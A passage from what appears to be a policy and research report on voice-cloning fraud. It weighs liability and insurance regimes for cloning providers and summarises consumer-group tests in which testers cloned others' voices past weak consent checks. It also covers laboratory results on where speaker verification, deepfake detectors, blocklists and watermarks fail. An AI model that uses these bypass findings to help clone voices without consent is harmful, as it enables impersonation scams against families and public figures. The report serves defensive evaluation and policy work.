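| Check costs $0.05 | 96% |
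| Check costs $2 | Never worthwhile |

A more accurate check helps only a little, because e cannot exceed 1. The frequency of misuse matters far more, since p could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than the invented figure. The cost of the check matters almost as much, and it includes the value lost by honest customers whom the check turns away. If the check rejected 2 percent of honest customers and each lost $20 of value, c would rise to $0.90 and the limit would fall to 33 percent.

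A provider can improve the result by checking selectively. Suppose a tenth of clones are made by new accounts using other people's recordings, and all the misuse comes from that tenth. Checking only those clones would cost a tenth as much as checking every clone and would remain worthwhile until displacement reached 96 percent. Fraudsters would then try to look like established customers, perhaps by buying old accounts, so the advantage would shrink over time.

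The formula counts everyone's gains and losses, but a provider that counts only its own will consider how often victims can make it pay. With the same invented values, it would run the check voluntarily only if it expected to pay for more than 37 percent of the losses, and most victims of a phone scam will never learn which service made the clone. The provider would also ignore displacement, because it saves the same amount whether a fraudster gives up or moves to a competitor. Liability on one company can therefore be too weak to make it check, or can lead it to run a check that only pushes the fraud elsewhere.

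### Providers too poor to pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a defendant with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. In his model, the right level of care x minimizes x + p(x)ℓ, where p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care and ℓ is the harm. If a risk-neutral firm is liable for all the harm it causes but has assets y smaller than ℓ, it will minimize x + p(x)y instead. It will then take too little care, and it may enter a business it should have stayed out of.

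Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, where a careful defendant owes nothing, than under strict liability, where even a careful defendant pays. Suppose, using the invented values above, that a provider makes 100,000 clones a year. Checking them all costs $50,000 and cuts the number of victims from ten to one. The provider pays for the checks out of subscription income, and courts could collect at most $60,000 from it.

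Under strict liability, the provider pays $60,000 if it skips the checks and $65,000 if it runs them ($50,000 for the checks and $15,000 for the one remaining victim), so it skips them. Under negligence, running the checks frees it from liability, so it runs them and pays $50,000 instead of $60,000. If courts could collect only $40,000 from the provider, it would skip the checks under either rule. Lovo's assets at bankruptcy would have covered about sixteen losses of $15,000.

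Shavell's ranking of negligence above strict liability may not hold for cloning services, because he treated care as effort rather than spending. Consent checks cost money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbors

Posner cites research showing that negligence liability reduces accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums. The main difficulty in applying it to cloning is that a judge or jury must decide, after the loss, which check was reasonable when the customer made the clone. Providers would have to guess which checks would be enough, and the answer would change as cloning improved. Negligence also doesn't discourage a high volume of business. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* explains that a company that has taken due care ignores the accidents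 that still happen. A provider with an adequate consent check would therefore have no reason to limit free anonymous trials, even if a few in every thousand went to fraudsters.

Strict liability would give a solvent provider a reason to limit those trials and let it choose the cheapest precautions, since it knows its own software best. But the provider earns only a subscription fee from an honest customer and could owe thousands of dollars for a dishonest one, so it would raise prices or refuse whole groups of customers. Higher prices would drive away hobbyists more readily than fraudsters. Assaf Hamdani, a law professor whom Zittrain cites, similarly argues that strict liability for online gatekeepers would deter too much.

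A safe harbor earned by screening would spare providers the guesswork. Lawmakers would list the required checks, and a provider that ran them would owe nothing for clones that slipped through. The safe harbor in the NO FAKES bill, by contrast, requires no screening from general services. An earned safe harbor has two weaknesses:

- Once providers qualify, they have little reason to do better, so the list must keep up with new tricks, such as using a clone to read the consent sentence.
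- The protection is valuable only if the provider would otherwise face liability. Where Section 230 or the *Cox* rule already shields providers, few would pay for checks to gain a second shield.

Lui and Miglionico propose that software developers and social media platforms obtain a license before launching such tools. They also suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision. A license requirement could constrain a provider with too little money to fear a lawsuit, though an unlicensed service abroad might ignore it.

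### Insurance

Insurance could compensate victims when the provider cannot, but a provider with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a defendant with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, and 70% of the premium goes toward losses the defendant would not otherwise have to pay. Lawmakers could make cover compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a client is and to weaken it when they cannot. Compulsory cover can also shut out firms with few assets.

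An insurer could test a provider's consent check fairly easily by opening an account and uploading a stranger's voice, but it would struggle to see how well the provider's staff handle complaints.

In Snape (2025), *Insurers sound the alarm on AI voice cloning's growing liability risks*, Erlisa King of the insurer Tokio Marine HCC says that underwriters ask how a client plans to use cloning, whether the speakers gave written consent, how the client stores biometric data, and what safeguards prevent misuse. The clients she describes are mostly businesses that use cloned voices, such as manufacturers with automated customer service, so the questions apply more to customers of cloning services than to providers.

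King reports few claims so far, mostly under the advertising and personal injury sections of ordinary policies. Those sections are better suited to claims by speakers whose voices a company used without permission than to claims by parents tricked into sending bail money. With so little loss history, insurers cannot yet set premiums according to how well a provider screens its customers, and King expects some policies to have lower coverage limits for AI cloning. Compulsory insurance would do little for fraud victims if insurers could exclude fraud.

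### Sharing losses with banks and platforms

Lui and Miglionico want software developers, social media platforms and the creators of deepfake scams to share liability. They also want platforms to share losses with financial firms. They would combine these measures with Britain's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to protect customers from foreseeable harm. They concede that each party's share is hard to identify, and that a victim would have to prove which step in the chain caused the loss.

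Under the formula, the way a loss is divided affects whether the provider checks its customers. If a provider, a platform and a bank each paid a third of every $15,000 loss, the check would save the provider at most $0.45 per clone but cost it $0.50, so the provider would still not check. Lawmakers could avoid this by charging the provider a larger share when it skipped the check. Having the bank refund the victim and then seek the provider's share itself would ease her burden, but the bank would still have to find out which service made the clone. Full refunds might make some bank customers less careful.

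One party's precautions also change the value of another's. *Multiple Gatekeepers* analyzes this interaction among gatekeepers in business deals and suggests reforms that would force them to cooperate. If banks stopped 80 percent of the payments that cloned calls produced, the provider's check would prevent only $0.27 of loss per clone and would no longer be worth its $0.50 cost. Blocking payments would not help the nurse whose cloned voice confessed to stealing painkillers, however, because nobody sent any money.

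### The case against a duty to check

Identity checks would end anonymous use. A dissident who narrates videos in a friend's voice, with the friend's agreement, would have to give a company his name along with his scripts. Checking only for the voice owner's consent would answer much of this privacy objection but make misuse harder to trace. The digital rights group CDT (2012) argued that limiting intermediaries' duties leaves more room for expression and new services. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed enforcement by private firms creates "unaccountable authority", and a rejected customer might have nobody to appeal to. A right to human review would help rejected customers, at some cost.

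Checks also create records that can leak, and people cannot replace a voice as they can a password. Leaked consent recordings would give thieves clean samples to clone, but they add little risk because the provider already holds the audio it cloned. Passports and face scans, however, would be new data for it to hold. Romero-Moreno, who wants identity verification before use, proposes "zero-retention" biometrics, which a company deletes after the check. That would limit leaks. A provider that deleted everything could not later prove that it had checked, so it could keep a dated record of the result without the recording.

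Requiring a live reading would exclude some people who have lost their speech, but providers could let a clinician or relative vouch for them. If one clone in 500 needed a $50 manual review, the average cost would rise by only $0.10 per clone. Impostors would also claim the exception, so reviewers would need medical evidence, which would make disabled customers give up more privacy than other customers.

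Large companies could absorb the cost of a duty more easily than small ones. If a checking system cost $200,000 a year, a provider that made 10 million clones would pay $0.02 for each, and one that made 100,000 would pay $2. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) discusses such side effects of stricter liability on prices, business models and investment. Small providers could narrow the gap by buying checks from a specialist that charges per use. Exempting small providers instead would make them an obvious choice for fraudsters. Even without a duty, insurers may favor established companies, since King says insurers prefer clients to use vetted outside providers with proper contracts, watermarking and tracking.

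## Hands-on tests of commercial services

Most providers forbid unauthorized cloning in their terms, but the terms don't show how many misusers a provider's checks stop. Journalists, campaigners and consumer groups have tried to find out by opening accounts and cloning the voices of people who took no part. Their results help estimate the share of misusers a check stops, which is one factor in the formula for when a check is worth its cost.

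### Early misuse and the first safeguards

ElevenLabs at first let anonymous users clone voices for free. In early 2023, social media users shared fake clips of celebrities, including one of the actress Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. The company acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and soon limited cloning to people who gave payment details, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023). About a year later, somebody used ElevenLabs' software to make the robocall in President Biden's voice.

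In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American nonprofit, tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six popular tools and obtained clips it considered dangerous in 80 percent of its tests (*Attack of the Clones*, 2024). ElevenLabs refused to clone the three Americans and two Britons but did clone Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Its block on public figures apparently didn't extend to politicians in continental Europe. A longer list still wouldn't protect private individuals, such as a man recorded in a wedding video, because providers wouldn't think to include them.

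The news outlet Proof examined eight cloning platforms the following month. It found that most made little or no attempt to confirm that the speaker had consented, according to letters Senator Maggie Hassan sent to three providers (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

### Consumer Reports' test of six services

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice cloning companies by its policy analyst Grace Gedye. Her team tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. The researchers also read each company's privacy policy and sent it questions, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. They noted what information each service asked for, what a clone cost, and whether the service used any technology to check the speaker's consent.

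| Company | What the customer had to provide | Consent step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descript | Name and email | Record a set consent statement | Harder to misuse, but not secure |
| ElevenLabs | $5 payment | Tick a box | Clone made |
| Lovo | Name and email | Tick a box | Clone made |
| PlayHT | Name and email | Tick a box | Clone made |
| Resemble AI | $1 payment | Record the voice live | Check failed, but the clone was unconvincing |
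| Speechify | Name and email | Tick a box | Clone made |

The sign-up details come from Claburn, a reporter for The Register, and the prices from NBC Miami, which republished an NBC News story.

The testers had no safeguards to bypass at the four companies that relied on self-attestation. A warning next to the checkbox might deter a prankster, but it will hardly deter someone planning to steal money with a fake plea for bail.

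Consumer Reports counted four services without meaningful safeguards, while NBC Miami counted five with safeguards that were easy to get around, because it included Resemble AI. The investigators got past Resemble AI's live recording step, but the clone they obtained was not "compelling", according to IT Brew. It might still fool a frightened parent on a bad phone line.

NBC called Descript's consent statement "somewhat effective", whereas IT Brew reported that a customer could easily get around it. Both descriptions could be fair, because the extra work of getting around the statement might deter a colleague with a grudge but probably not a professional fraudster.

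Paid services did not always require payment before cloning a voice either. A journalist later cloned a voice without starting the three-day trial on PlayKit, a PlayHT app that charges $5.99 a week after the trial, according to TechRadar's *I cloned my voice in seconds using a free AI app*.

### How the companies answered

Consumer Reports sent its questions in November 2024, and several companies defended their practices, Claburn reported. Speechify did not answer, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

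ElevenLabs listed several safeguards in its response:

- customer screening
- a "voice CAPTCHA", a spoken test for whoever is making the clone
- a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures
- signed data attached to the audio it generates, which Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reported it was still introducing

The answer seems hard to reconcile with the checkbox that Consumer Reports encountered. The discrepancy probably arose because ElevenLabs reserved its voice test for professional clones, as its safety page suggests.

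Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Its live recording step was stronger than a ticked box, but a team of consumer researchers got past it, so "robust" overstates its strength.

Consumer Reports also objected to marketing that encourages deception. Claburn reported that PlayHT listed "pranks" among the uses of its voice tools in a blog post. A customer who reads that post has good reason to think nobody will mind if he falsely declares that he has the speaker's permission.

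Gradient Flow reported that some companies' privacy policies reserved the right to train models on customers' voice data or share it with others, although some companies described more protective practices in their answers. If a customer uploads a stranger's voice under a false attestation, the provider may acquire training data from someone who has never heard of the company. The Illinois plaintiffs make a similar objection, but they allege that companies collected the recordings themselves.

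### What Consumer Reports recommended

Consumer Reports wanted providers, "at a bare minimum", to confirm the speaker's consent with a technical check and to find out who their customers are, according to the letters published by the Joint Economic Committee. Its fuller list, as Gradient Flow summarizes it, recommended that providers:

- have the speaker record a unique consent statement
- collect credit card details and adopt "know your customer" practices
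- watermark generated audio and offer tools to detect it
- screen text for harmful requests
- consider making clones under staff supervision instead of letting customers make their own
- collect and keep as little customer data as possible

Demands that providers know more about their customers conflict with demands that they hold less data about them. A provider could reduce the conflict by keeping only the dated result of each check.

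Consumer Reports also asked the FTC and state attorneys general to use their existing powers, and suggested legislation barring companies from selling cloning tools without basic safeguards. It later took the FTC a petition with more than 75,000 signatures, according to its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*. In May 2025 its technology policy director asked senators for clearer accountability rules for tools and platforms (Brookman 2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*). Claburn reported that Gedye acknowledged open-source software complicates the matter but still thought it was worth pressing American companies.

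Experts whom IT Brew interviewed were less sure that providers would bear the burden. Visar Berisha of Arizona State University expected it to fall on individual consumers, because he doubted that governments were willing to change policy. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted videoconferencing companies to take some responsibility too, since impostors use their services.

### The Speechify tests

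In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed its complaint about Speechify with the FTC and state attorneys general. Its testers, who included law students at UCLA, used free and paid accounts on Speechify's regular reading service and on Speechify Studio, a separate product for creators and businesses. They cloned the voices of a private individual and former President Biden, and Speechify did not stop either clone.

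They then typed in scripts based on known scams. Speechify generated all of the examples the federation lists, in both stock and cloned voices.

| Scam script | Voice the scam needs | Could a working consent check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A parcel is stuck over an unpaid $1.45 fee | Any | No |
| The tax agency threatens criminal charges | Any | No |
| A boss needs five $100 gift cards | The boss's | Yes |
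| A grandchild needs $5,000 for bail | The grandchild's | Yes |

A consent check would not stop the parcel and tax scams, because they work just as well with a stock voice. To stop them, a provider would have to screen the text or be able to trace the customer. The testers saw no sign of text screening, and Speechify says in its terms that it does not systematically review what users submit.

It's less clear that Speechify should have refused the scripts, since a bank might need the same words for a fraud-awareness video. A provider could instead send a script to a human reviewer only when the account is new, the voice was recently cloned and the script urgently asks for money. That would catch the bail script in a grandchild's voice but probably miss the parcel scam in a stock voice.

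Speechify Studio's reading step failed more clearly. It asks the customer to read a set script aloud, but the testers found that it accepted speech that did not match. A reading is evidence of consent only if the provider confirms that the words are right, the reading is live, and the voice matches the one to be cloned. The words are probably the easiest to check, because ordinary speech recognition software could compare the recording with the script.

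Accounts of the Consumer Reports assessment mention only a checkbox at Speechify, so the company may have added the reading step later. If so, a simple count of companies with a consent step would have shown an improvement.

Speechify also makes Studio customers declare that they are not submitting the voices of celebrities or politicians. The testers nonetheless cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone repeat the message of the 2024 robocall. ElevenLabs had refused to clone Biden's voice for CCDH two years earlier, so blocking a famous politician was feasible. Speechify itself promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator", listed on its platform as "Mr. President". The federation found no evidence of consent or a license for that voice.

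The federation claims that Speechify's sign-up process, which asks only for an email address, leaves no digital trail to a real person. That is probably overstated for paying customers. The federation lists voice cloning as a feature of paid Studio plans, which start at $19 a month, and says that Speechify charges for a full year at once. A customer on the cheapest plan would pay $228, normally by a method that leaves a record. But the testers found that the paywall could be bypassed, and the $228 charge would deter few fraudsters who expect $5,000 from a single bail call.

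Speechify requires business customers who build on its software, but not ordinary users, to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. It does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaint. The complaint was written to persuade regulators to act. It describes successful attempts without saying how many attempts the testers made or whether any failed, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

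### What providers require now

Neither Consumer Reports nor the federation tested the services of OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft or xAI. The table's entries for those companies come from their own published instructions. The entries for Descript and Resemble AI describe their practice in March 2025.

| Provider | Consent step | Hands-on result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Speaker reads a fixed consent sentence | Not tested by either group |
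| Google Cloud | Speaker reads a fixed consent sentence | Not tested by either group |
| Microsoft | Speaker states their own name and the company's | Not tested by either group |
| xAI | None in its instructions | Not tested by either group |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Harder to misuse, but not secure |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Check failed, clone unconvincing |
| ElevenLabs | Customer's word for instant clones, a technological check for professional ones | Clone made after a ticked box |
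| Speechify | Ticked box and a script to read | Reading not checked |

OpenAI requires customers to go through its sales team, which is close to the supervised cloning that Consumer Reports recommended. Such restrictions also make a service harder to test.

Outsiders have tested the strictest services least because they are harder to access. A campaigner can open a Speechify account in minutes but would have to persuade OpenAI's sales team to grant access, and might then have to agree to terms that forbid the test. The consent sentences at OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft look better on paper than a ticked box, but so did Speechify's reading step. Regulators would therefore need some way to test the stricter services before using them as a model.

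### From one failed check to a failure rate

Gedye's team chose companies with varied approaches to safety, so "four out of six" is not an estimate for the whole market. The results are also partly out of date, because Lovo has since filed for liquidation and Speechify seems to have changed its sign-up process.

A single successful bypass is strong evidence against a checkbox, which works the same way every time, but much weaker evidence against a check that analyzes a recording, because the result can vary between attempts. If testers get through on their only try, they can be 95 percent confident only that the check passes at least 5 percent of such attempts. Three successes in three tries would raise that lower bound to about 37 percent. Likewise, a check that blocks 30 attempts in a row might still pass nearly 10 percent of such attempts.

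Even a precise failure rate would not show what share of misusers a check stops, because fraudsters can try again. If a check passes 10 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, about 65 percent of people who each try ten times would get through. A provider could therefore improve a mediocre check considerably by locking accounts after a few failed attempts.

Testers also differ from criminals in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Fraudsters often have more patience and more tools than consumer researchers, so they may get past safeguards that stopped a tester. But unlike researchers, fraudsters have reason to fear leaving a record of their name or card, so hands-on tests may underestimate how much identity checks and small payments deter them.

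The testers also stopped once they had the audio. ElevenLabs says it monitors accounts and bans serious violators, so it might catch some misuse later, but that would be too late for a victim who has already paid.

The testers tried to get an unauthorized clone past each check, but they did not report how often the checks rejected speakers who had consented, including those whose voices had changed through illness. By this measure, a provider that refused nearly everyone would get an excellent score.

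In letters dated April 16, 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo and Speechify for some of the missing figures. She asked how many unauthorized cloning attempts each company had detected, and how many of those it had caught before the clone was made. She also asked how often real-time blocks on public figures succeeded, how many customers each company had banned for scams, and how it kept them from returning.

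Full answers would be more informative than another round of test accounts, but they would cover only the attempts that the companies noticed. To estimate how many attempts a company misses, an auditor could make a known number of unauthorized attempts without warning its staff and then compare that number with the company's count.

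## Laboratory evidence on consent and identity checks

Hands-on tests can show that someone got past a check, but they seldom show how often the check fails. Laboratory researchers can measure failure rates because they know beforehand which recordings are genuine and can run thousands of attempts. They usually test one part of a check at a time, on fairly clean recordings, so checks in a working service would probably fail somewhat more often.

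### The steps of a consent check

A thorough consent check has five steps, and each one stops a different kind of cheating.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker reads a fresh sentence that names the speaker and the use | Reuse of an old recording | Any new recording, real or synthetic |
| Software transcribes the reading | A reading of the wrong words | The right words in the wrong voice |
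| Speaker verification compares the reading with the sample to be cloned | A customer who reads the sentence himself and uploads a stranger's voice | A good clone of the stranger |
| A live-speech test looks for playback or synthesis | Clones and replayed recordings that it detects | Those that it misses |
| The provider stores a record | A later dispute about who agreed to what | Any harm done before the dispute |

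Hugging Face's October 2025 demonstration covers the first two steps. For each session, a language model writes two sentences. In one, the speaker agrees to let a named cloning model use their voice. The other covers an everyday topic, such as the weather, and adds a variety of vowels and consonants. Hugging Face recommends recording straight from a microphone because a customer could have doctored an uploaded file.

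The demonstration then clones the voice from that same recording, so the person cloned is whoever read the sentence and no speaker match is needed. This method doesn't work for customers who want to clone older recordings, such as an audiobook producer with an archive. Their provider has to compare the voice in those recordings with the voice in the consent recording.

The consent sentence names the model but not the customer or the purpose. The words "I give my consent to use my voice for generating audio" could apply equally to an audiobook or a ransom call, so a stored copy would settle few disputes about what the speaker had agreed to.

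For professional clones, Saygili and colleagues add the speaker match. Their Turkish service draws a sentence from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes. A speech recognizer checks that the right words were read, and the voice must match the uploaded recordings. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes how such a match works. The software averages the speaker embeddings of samples known to be genuine and measures how closely that average points in the same direction as the new recording's embedding. A score above a chosen threshold counts as the same person.

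The Turkish service records the customer's statement of consent alongside the voice. It never stores the speaker embeddings, and it deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. That is good for privacy, but the recorded reading would be much better evidence in a dispute than the customer's statement.

A license to use a recording does not replace the speaker's consent or an identity check. In *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), researchers cloned voices from licensed speech collections without asking the speakers. They acknowledged that a dataset license is not consent to cloning, and they restricted the synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research.

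### False acceptance and false rejection

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes a request it should have stopped, and a false rejection when it stops a request it should have passed. Raising the threshold for a speaker match makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 cloning requests, and 1 percent lack the speaker's consent. Its check approves 2 percent of those and rejects 3 percent of the rest.

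| | Requests | Passed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker did not consent | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |
| Speaker consented | 990,000 | 960,300 | 29,700 |

The check stops nearly all the misuse, but three out of four people it rejects are honest. If only 0.1 percent of requests lacked consent, 97 percent of the people rejected would be honest. A support worker handling complaints about rejections would therefore be right to believe most of them, and an impostor could exploit that.

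Reviewing the 29,700 honest rejections by hand, at the $50 per review assumed earlier, would add about $1.49 to the cost of every request. Allowing a second attempt would cost far less. If attempts were independent, only 891 honest speakers would fail twice, though the number of unauthorized clones would rise from 200 to 396. But someone whose voice has changed through illness will probably fail every time.

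Saygili and colleagues report better rates than these. With their threshold at 0.45, the speaker match rejected 0.5 percent of genuine readings and accepted 0.45 percent of impostors. At those rates, the check would let through 45 unauthorized clones and turn away 4,950 honest speakers in the same million requests. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from 13 speakers, who supplied 84 genuine pairs of recordings and 2,460 impostor pairs. Even with no failures in 84 independent genuine attempts, the true rejection rate could be as high as 3.5 percent.

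The impostors in that test were also other people speaking in their own voices, so 0.45 percent is the chance that a customer gets through by reading the sentence himself. The test did not measure how often a customer would get through by having a clone read it.

### Speaker verification against clones

Hong, Jiang and colleagues tested speech cloned from 50 Mandarin speakers against a speaker verification model in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026). They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of real speech from each speaker, and set the verification model's threshold so that it accepted only one ordinary impostor in 10,000.

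The model accepted 43 percent of the clones from one system, 56 percent from another and 83 percent from the third. The clones' average similarity to the real speakers ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the two ranges overlap, any threshold high enough to reject the clones would also have rejected many genuine speakers.

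An impostor with only a short clip, rather than 20 minutes of audio, might still pass the consent check. In the Turkish tests, instant clones made from five seconds of audio averaged 0.56 in similarity to the real speaker, which is well above the check's threshold of 0.45 if it uses the same measure. The service refuses to generate any sentence it is waiting for a customer to read aloud, so its own clones cannot pass its check, but it cannot stop other companies' tools from generating that sentence.

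This weakness is hard to remove because developers of cloning systems judge their clones with the same kind of similarity score that speaker verification uses. A better clone is therefore, almost by definition, more likely to be accepted. A speaker match still stops careless customers, but stopping a prepared one depends mostly on the live-speech test.

### Tests for live speech

A live-speech test must detect both recordings played through a loudspeaker and synthetic speech. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) proposes using a smart speaker's multiple microphones to detect playback, and reports that most existing voice authentication systems are vulnerable to playback attacks. Synthetic speech is the greater problem for a cloning provider that asks the speaker to say a new sentence.

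King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, identifies two basic limits of synthetic speech detectors: they struggle with audio from unfamiliar kinds of generators, and they all label some genuine speech as fake.

Detectors can make far more errors on speech from cloning systems they were not trained on. Researchers often summarize a detector by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Hong and colleagues' best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83 percent on clones from the three systems it had trained on and 24.84 percent on speech from eight newer systems. The second test used only 326 clips, but a thirtyfold increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

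Freely available detectors do even worse on current generators. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight. The best had an equal error rate of 28.98 percent, and five performed close to chance. Converting the audio to MP3 raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7 to 48.4 percent, so an honest customer's file format could affect the result.

Commercial detectors appear to be much better than downloadable ones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard from Podonos, which tests detectors on 4,524 English clips and does not publish which are real. Half the clips are real, and the rest come from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs. Neural Defend, the authors' own company, came first with three errors. The eleven most accurate entries, all commercial, each missed at most 2.8 percent of the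 synthetic clips and flagged at most 2.9 percent of the real ones. Nine of the eleven downloadable detectors scored between 48 and 63 percent, where guessing would score 50.

Two well-known commercial detectors did much worse. Hive missed 30.5 percent of the synthetic clips, and Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7 percent of the real ones as synthetic. The best scores may also overstate how well the detectors work. Most vendors ran their own detectors and submitted the answers, and each vendor sees its score before deciding whether to publish it. The real clips come from three widely used public collections of speech, so a detector may have been trained on them. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate phone calls but has not published results for them.

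The detector's quality greatly affects how well the whole check works. Suppose all 10,000 customers without consent in the earlier example use clones, and 60 percent of the clones pass the speaker match, roughly the average that Hong and colleagues found. A detector that misses 2 percent of those 6,000 clones would let 120 through, while one that misses 25 percent would let 1,500 through.

Human listeners would not be a reliable backup check. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants judged clips from 138 speech systems. They recognized 71.2 percent of the fakes, about the same as in 2021, but only 64.1 percent of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7 percent. A reviewer with the same accuracy would turn away more than a third of honest speakers.

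Live-speech tests would also exclude people who have lost their speech and talk through a synthesizer. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* sets this group aside as an edge case.

### Blocking a list of voices

Some providers also refuse to clone the voices of listed public figures. This requires nothing from the customer, but it is statistically much harder than checking consent, because a consent check compares one voice with one other, while a blocklist compares each upload with every voice on the list.

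Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. If the list protects 5,000 voices, about 39 percent of innocent customers would match someone on it, because the chance of matching nobody is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 percent. With 300 voices on the list, about 3 percent would match someone. The threshold that Saygili and colleagues use works well for a single comparison, but it would flag 74 percent of innocent customers when checking them against those 300 voices.

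To wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of customers with a list of 5,000 voices, the software could make only about one false match in 500,000 comparisons. The provider would have to raise the matching threshold, and more clones and recordings of the protected people would then go undetected. It could instead ask flagged customers for a live reading, but if the list flags 39 percent of customers, it might as well ask everyone.

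*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, July 2026) tested this kind of matching on professional voice actors. Kato collected about 63 hours of demo recordings from 1,168 Japanese actors and cut them into segments of three to four seconds. The list consisted of roughly 1,100 actors from talent agencies. Kato then cloned actors on the list and 65 freelancers who were not on it, and set the threshold at the point where the two kinds of error were equally common on real speech.

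The table gives results for one cloning system, real recordings and invented voices. One encoder was trained on English speech and the other on Japanese voice actors.

| Outcome | English encoder | Voice-actor encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a listed actor scores too low to match that actor | 32% | 18% |
| Clone of a listed actor points to a different listed actor | 19% | 1.5% |
| Clone of an unlisted actor matches someone on the list | 54% | 14% |
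| Real recording of an unlisted actor matches someone on the list | 49% | 18% |
| Invented voice, copied from nobody, matches someone on the list | 17% | 12% |

With the English encoder, about half of the freelancers' own recordings would have set off the block. A higher threshold, set so that only 1 percent of comparisons on real speech gave a false match, reduced wrongful accusations from 19 percent to 0.3 percent, but the system then recognized 14 percent of listed actors' clones, down from 68 percent.

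Voice actors are an unusually hard test because they perform in many styles and their voices tend to sound alike to the software. It would probably be more accurate with ordinary customers. But a list of celebrities would include many actors, and professional narrators are among the people most likely to want a clone of their own voice.

The arithmetic above also assumes that mistakes are independent, but Kato's results suggest they cluster. With the English encoder, real recordings of freelancers matched an average of 3.9 listed actors, yet about half matched nobody. If so, a blocklist would flag fewer innocent customers than the simple calculation predicts, but it would flag the same people whenever they tried.

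The English encoder also confused female actors with someone else 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for male actors. The gap disappeared with the voice-actor encoder. A provider that tests its blocklist only on English speakers could miss a problem like this.

Kato concludes that similarity scores are suitable for flagging recordings for human review but not for automatic enforcement, and that the software should be able to return no answer when the evidence is close. Letting it skip the least certain half of the segments cut identification errors from 13.3 to 4.4 percent. The remaining cases would still be difficult for human reviewers. In a test Kato cites, 56 percent of 798 regular viewers of an online performer accepted a different person's voice as the performer's.

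### Watermarks

Providers can add a watermark, a signal that people can't hear but software can detect, to the speech they generate. Like the mark that the EU's AI Act requires, a watermark cannot show consent. It could still help with consent checks, because a provider could scan each consent reading for other companies' watermarks and reject any found to be synthetic.

Ordinary file compression does little damage to the best watermarks. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested two established watermarks with detectors set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of unmarked clips. After MP3 and similar compression, one watermark was still detectable in every clip and the other in at least 83 percent. Neural codecs, which convert speech into a compact code and then generate the sound afresh, did far more harm. After four of the newer ones, the detectors found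 the watermark in about 2 percent of clips or fewer, hardly more than the false alarm rate.

Juvela also trained a new watermark to withstand two neural codecs. It was still detectable in 63 percent of clips after one codec it had not been trained on, and in 77 percent after another. After three codecs in a row, it was detectable in only 22 percent. The new watermark was also less resistant to echo than the established ones.

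Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, made similar progress with another design. Their F1 score combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect detector. After speech passed through neural codecs, an older watermark scored between 0.03 and 0.08, and theirs scored between 0.84 and 0.98. They note that voice calls and video conferences routinely pass speech through codecs and noise removal, so a watermark can be lost without anyone trying to remove it. A phone line's narrow frequency range seems less of a threat, since even the older watermark survived when they tested that effect alone.

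For a consent check, a watermark detector's false alarm rate matters as much as whether the watermark survives. At a 1 percent rate, the detector would wrongly flag 9,900 of the 990,000 honest readings in the earlier example, so a provider would need a much stricter setting than researchers usually report. A missing watermark does not prove that a clip is a real recording, because the clip may come from a generator that never adds one.

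### Recordings altered to resist cloning

Speakers can also try to protect themselves by altering their recordings before they post them. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small disturbance that shifts the features cloning systems use to copy a voice. The disturbance also makes speech recognition software transcribe the wrong words, so that a system training on the recording learns the wrong pronunciation. A model of human hearing keeps the disturbance as faint as possible.

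Tests of the method covered 16 open-source systems and three commercial services, run by ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax. On the commercial services, the clones' average similarity to the real speaker fell from 0.689 to 0.203. Most clones with a score that low would fail even an ordinary speaker match.

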